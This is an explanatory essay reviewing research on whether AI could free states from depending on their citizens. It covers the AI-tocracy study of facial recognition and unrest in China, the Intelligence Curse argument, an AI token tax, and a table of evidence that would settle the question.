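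After the draft ended, the state also still depended on its citizens in other ways. Men who no longer had to serve still worked and paid taxes, and the state could have needed them as soldiers again. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state ceasing to depend on its citizens in several ways at once, which no country has tried.

### What did facial recognition do to unrest in China?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the most direct evidence on AI. It examines whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and what happens to the companies that sell the technology.

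They combined three sets of records. GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports, supplied 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. The finance ministry's records contained almost three million government contracts. They matched these to 7,837 companies that work on facial recognition and found about 28,000 contracts with police and other security agencies. The police in one city in Heilongjiang province had ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

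They first compared each prefecture, usually a city and the area around it, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (roughly 18 incidents), security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. That was about 0.7 of an extra contract, compared with the average prefecture's 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it.

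A fast-growing city might still have both more protests and more money for technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to isolate unrest that was unconnected with police budgets. A thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home, but it shouldn't otherwise change what the police order months later. They combined 18 weather measures with one another and with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, then used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors. Using only the unrest that these predicted, they found a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38.

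The larger figure calls for some caution because the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24. The weather predicted unrest strongly only in combination with unrest elsewhere, so the test is less like a natural experiment than it first appears. An effect of 0.2 to 0.25 seems the safest reading, which is still a clear response.

It is harder to tell whether facial recognition reduces protest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look like a cause of protest. The researchers instead looked at weather that usually brings protesters out, and tested if it had less effect where police already owned more of the technology. An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. Where police had also bought surveillance cameras, the reduction was at least half.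 Cameras alone made no noticeable difference.

As a check, Beraja and colleagues looked at facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks, and found no clear effect on unrest. The main result therefore probably doesn't just reflect well-run, modern cities. The basic estimate is borderline statistically significant, but the evidence is stronger when the researchers account for changes in population.

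News reports are also an imperfect way to count protests in a country that censors the news. The researchers reply that censors have mostly left local unrest alone, and that protests, demands and threats all gave similar results even though some are more sensitive than others. These findings help, but if police who buy facial recognition also get better at keeping protests out of the news, some of the measured decline would be a decline in reporting.

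### The companies that sold it

Companies did well after their first contract with a security agency in a prefecture that had recently had more unrest than usual. Within two years, such a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers, for example a system that recognises shoppers. Companies with these contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another kind of public body in a place with similar unrest. That is a large change, because very few companies export at all.

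These numbers count registered products, and a minor tool counts as much as a major one. The program that sorted products by customer was right about 72% of the time, so the split between government and commercial software is approximate. Companies that never won a government contract didn't seem to suffer, but the study can't show whether facial recognition drew talent away from other kinds of AI.

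In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), three of the same researchers, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, explain the commercial gains. A company that works for the police may get access to an enormous amount of video, and it can reuse what its software learns. The researchers compared contracts with agencies that had many cameras to contracts with agencies that had few. Companies with the data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software. A government that watches its people closely may therefore also help its AI industry, which is a more troubling civilian benefit than those from aircraft or radar research.

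Other governments can buy this technology from China. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import it, especially in years of domestic unrest. A ruler can therefore depend less on his police without having a domestic AI industry.

### Did Chinese officials need people less?

One result in *AI-tocracy* bears directly on the dependence argument. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Software had taken over some of the surveillance, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but the departments still needed people to interpret what it found.

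The study doesn't show whether local governments then treated people worse. Suppose villagers protest about a factory that pollutes their river. Officials might buy cameras and also clean up the river, or buy cameras so they can leave it dirty. Unrest would fall in both cases. The dependence argument predicts the second response, which the study didn't measure.

Officials' reaction to unrest also shows that they still worried about what people might do. Beraja and colleagues don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their procurement records end in 2019, however, and today's systems can do much more than match faces.

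### Would AI be worse than oil?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine extend the comparison with oil from governments to companies. They expect AI to take office jobs, starting with a freeze on junior hiring and moving on to layoffs of more senior staff. Income would go to the owners of AI, energy and land. Companies would stop paying people well and states would stop educating them, because neither would earn anything by it.

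Drago and Laine think this would be worse than the oil curse because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to prepare their people for other work, while AI keeps improving. Oil states also need people to run ministries and armies, and AI could do that work too. A ruler who feared a revolt might share the wealth, as Oman's did, but Drago and Laine doubt this would last once he could detect a revolt early and defeat it with drones. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary for avoiding the curse, and they want to keep human work valuable for as long as possible.

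They suggest watching where a government gets its money for warning signs. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, and a much larger share would suggest that the curse was taking hold. Ireland complicates this test because it gets more than a quarter of its tax revenue from companies, largely a few American multinationals, and is still a democracy with good schools. But those companies employ many Irish people, and an AI company might not.

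Drago and Laine also assume that powerful institutions care about people only if people bring in money or can threaten their power, which is too strong. Governments pay for the lifelong care of people with severe disabilities, who may never pay tax and pose no threat to those in power. Their relatives vote, and so do strangers who think such care is right, but then the care comes from voters' sense of decency and has little to do with the treasury's interest in future taxpayers.

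### Why the tie might hold

People keep the right to vote when they stop paying taxes. The United States banned poll taxes in federal elections in 1964, and pensioners vote although most have stopped earning wages. Few politicians dare to cut their benefits. If millions of people lost their jobs to AI, they could still vote and would have more time to do so.

This objection is strong as long as elections are held and the losers leave office. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what happens when a government tries to ignore the result. In South Korea, the legislators' vote counted because enough soldiers were reluctant to stop it. The right to vote may last long after the state stops needing taxpayers, but it would be much less secure if the state also stopped needing soldiers.

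A government can also tax AI. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. At a rate of 10%, the government would collect ten cents on a customer's $1 bill. Only final customers would pay, not businesses that use AI to make something else. Each country would tax the AI used on its territory, so poor countries would get some revenue even if every AI company were American or Chinese.

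Such a tax could pay for schools, but it wouldn't by itself give the government a reason to build them. Irwin and colleagues share the worry that states funded by AI revenue will lose interest in their citizens, and want the tax in place before that happens. Kulveit and colleagues add that people who live on payments from the state depend on it more than it depends on them. If those payments were most people's only income, a tax on what they bought would mostly return the state's own money to it.

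Alaska offers some hope. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil. Residents get angry with politicians who cut the dividend, and their anger matters because they can vote. A regular payment that everybody can see gives people a reason to watch the source of the money.

Competition among the powerful might also keep a state serving its people. In 1867 Britain's Conservatives gave the vote to many working men, partly to outdo the Liberals. An AI company, a general and a president who distrust one another may each want the public as an ally. But this works only if public support still helps to win the contest, which it would not if drones alone could decide the outcome.

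Competition between states could instead weaken a government's reasons to serve its people. If a government wanted only to gain on its rival, it would see spending on citizens who add nothing to its strength as a waste. A government would keep spending on them only if it cared about them for their own sake or feared losing an election.

Finally, AI may replace people only partly for a long time. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, AI takes over every task within a fixed period, and wages rise at first, then collapse before the last task is automated. The date of the collapse depends on the assumption that AI can eventually do every task. If a tenth of the work still needs people, that tenth limits total output, and those who can do it may earn more than ever.

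If AI automates only part of the work a state needs, how much this protects citizens depends on how many of them can do the rest. Millions of people keep their influence if the remaining work is nursing, teaching and repairs, but only a few thousand do if it is maintaining chip factories and drone fleets, and they might use that influence for themselves. Even so, partial automation gives voters time to write rules while the state still needs their work.

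### What evidence would settle it?

The dependence argument makes predictions that people could check before automation is complete.

| What happens | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A democracy's revenue from wage taxes falls sharply | It cuts schools and health care more than similar countries do | Spending holds up, and parties still lose elections and leave office |
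| Police replace patrols with AI | Officials stop settling the complaints behind protests | Officials settle as many complaints as before |
| AI puts many people permanently out of work | Parties ignore them, or restrict their right to vote | Parties compete for them as they do for pensioners |
| A leader tries to overrule a legislature or an election | He succeeds more often where few people operate the security forces | Courts, officials and crowds stop him just as often |

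Researchers could start testing the second row now. They could combine the data that Beraja and colleagues collected with Chinese records of local spending and officials' answers to petitions, and see whether officials became less responsive after buying facial recognition. The first row will take longer to test, and a good test would compare countries that taxed AI in different ways.

The last row would be the most informative, but waiting for it would be risky, since Kulveit and colleagues fear that citizens who lost control in this way might never regain it. A legislature could ask a simpler question each year, which is how many people would have to cooperate before an automated unit could act inside the country. The number is probably still large for the American armed forces as a whole, but it could be very small for a single drone swarm.
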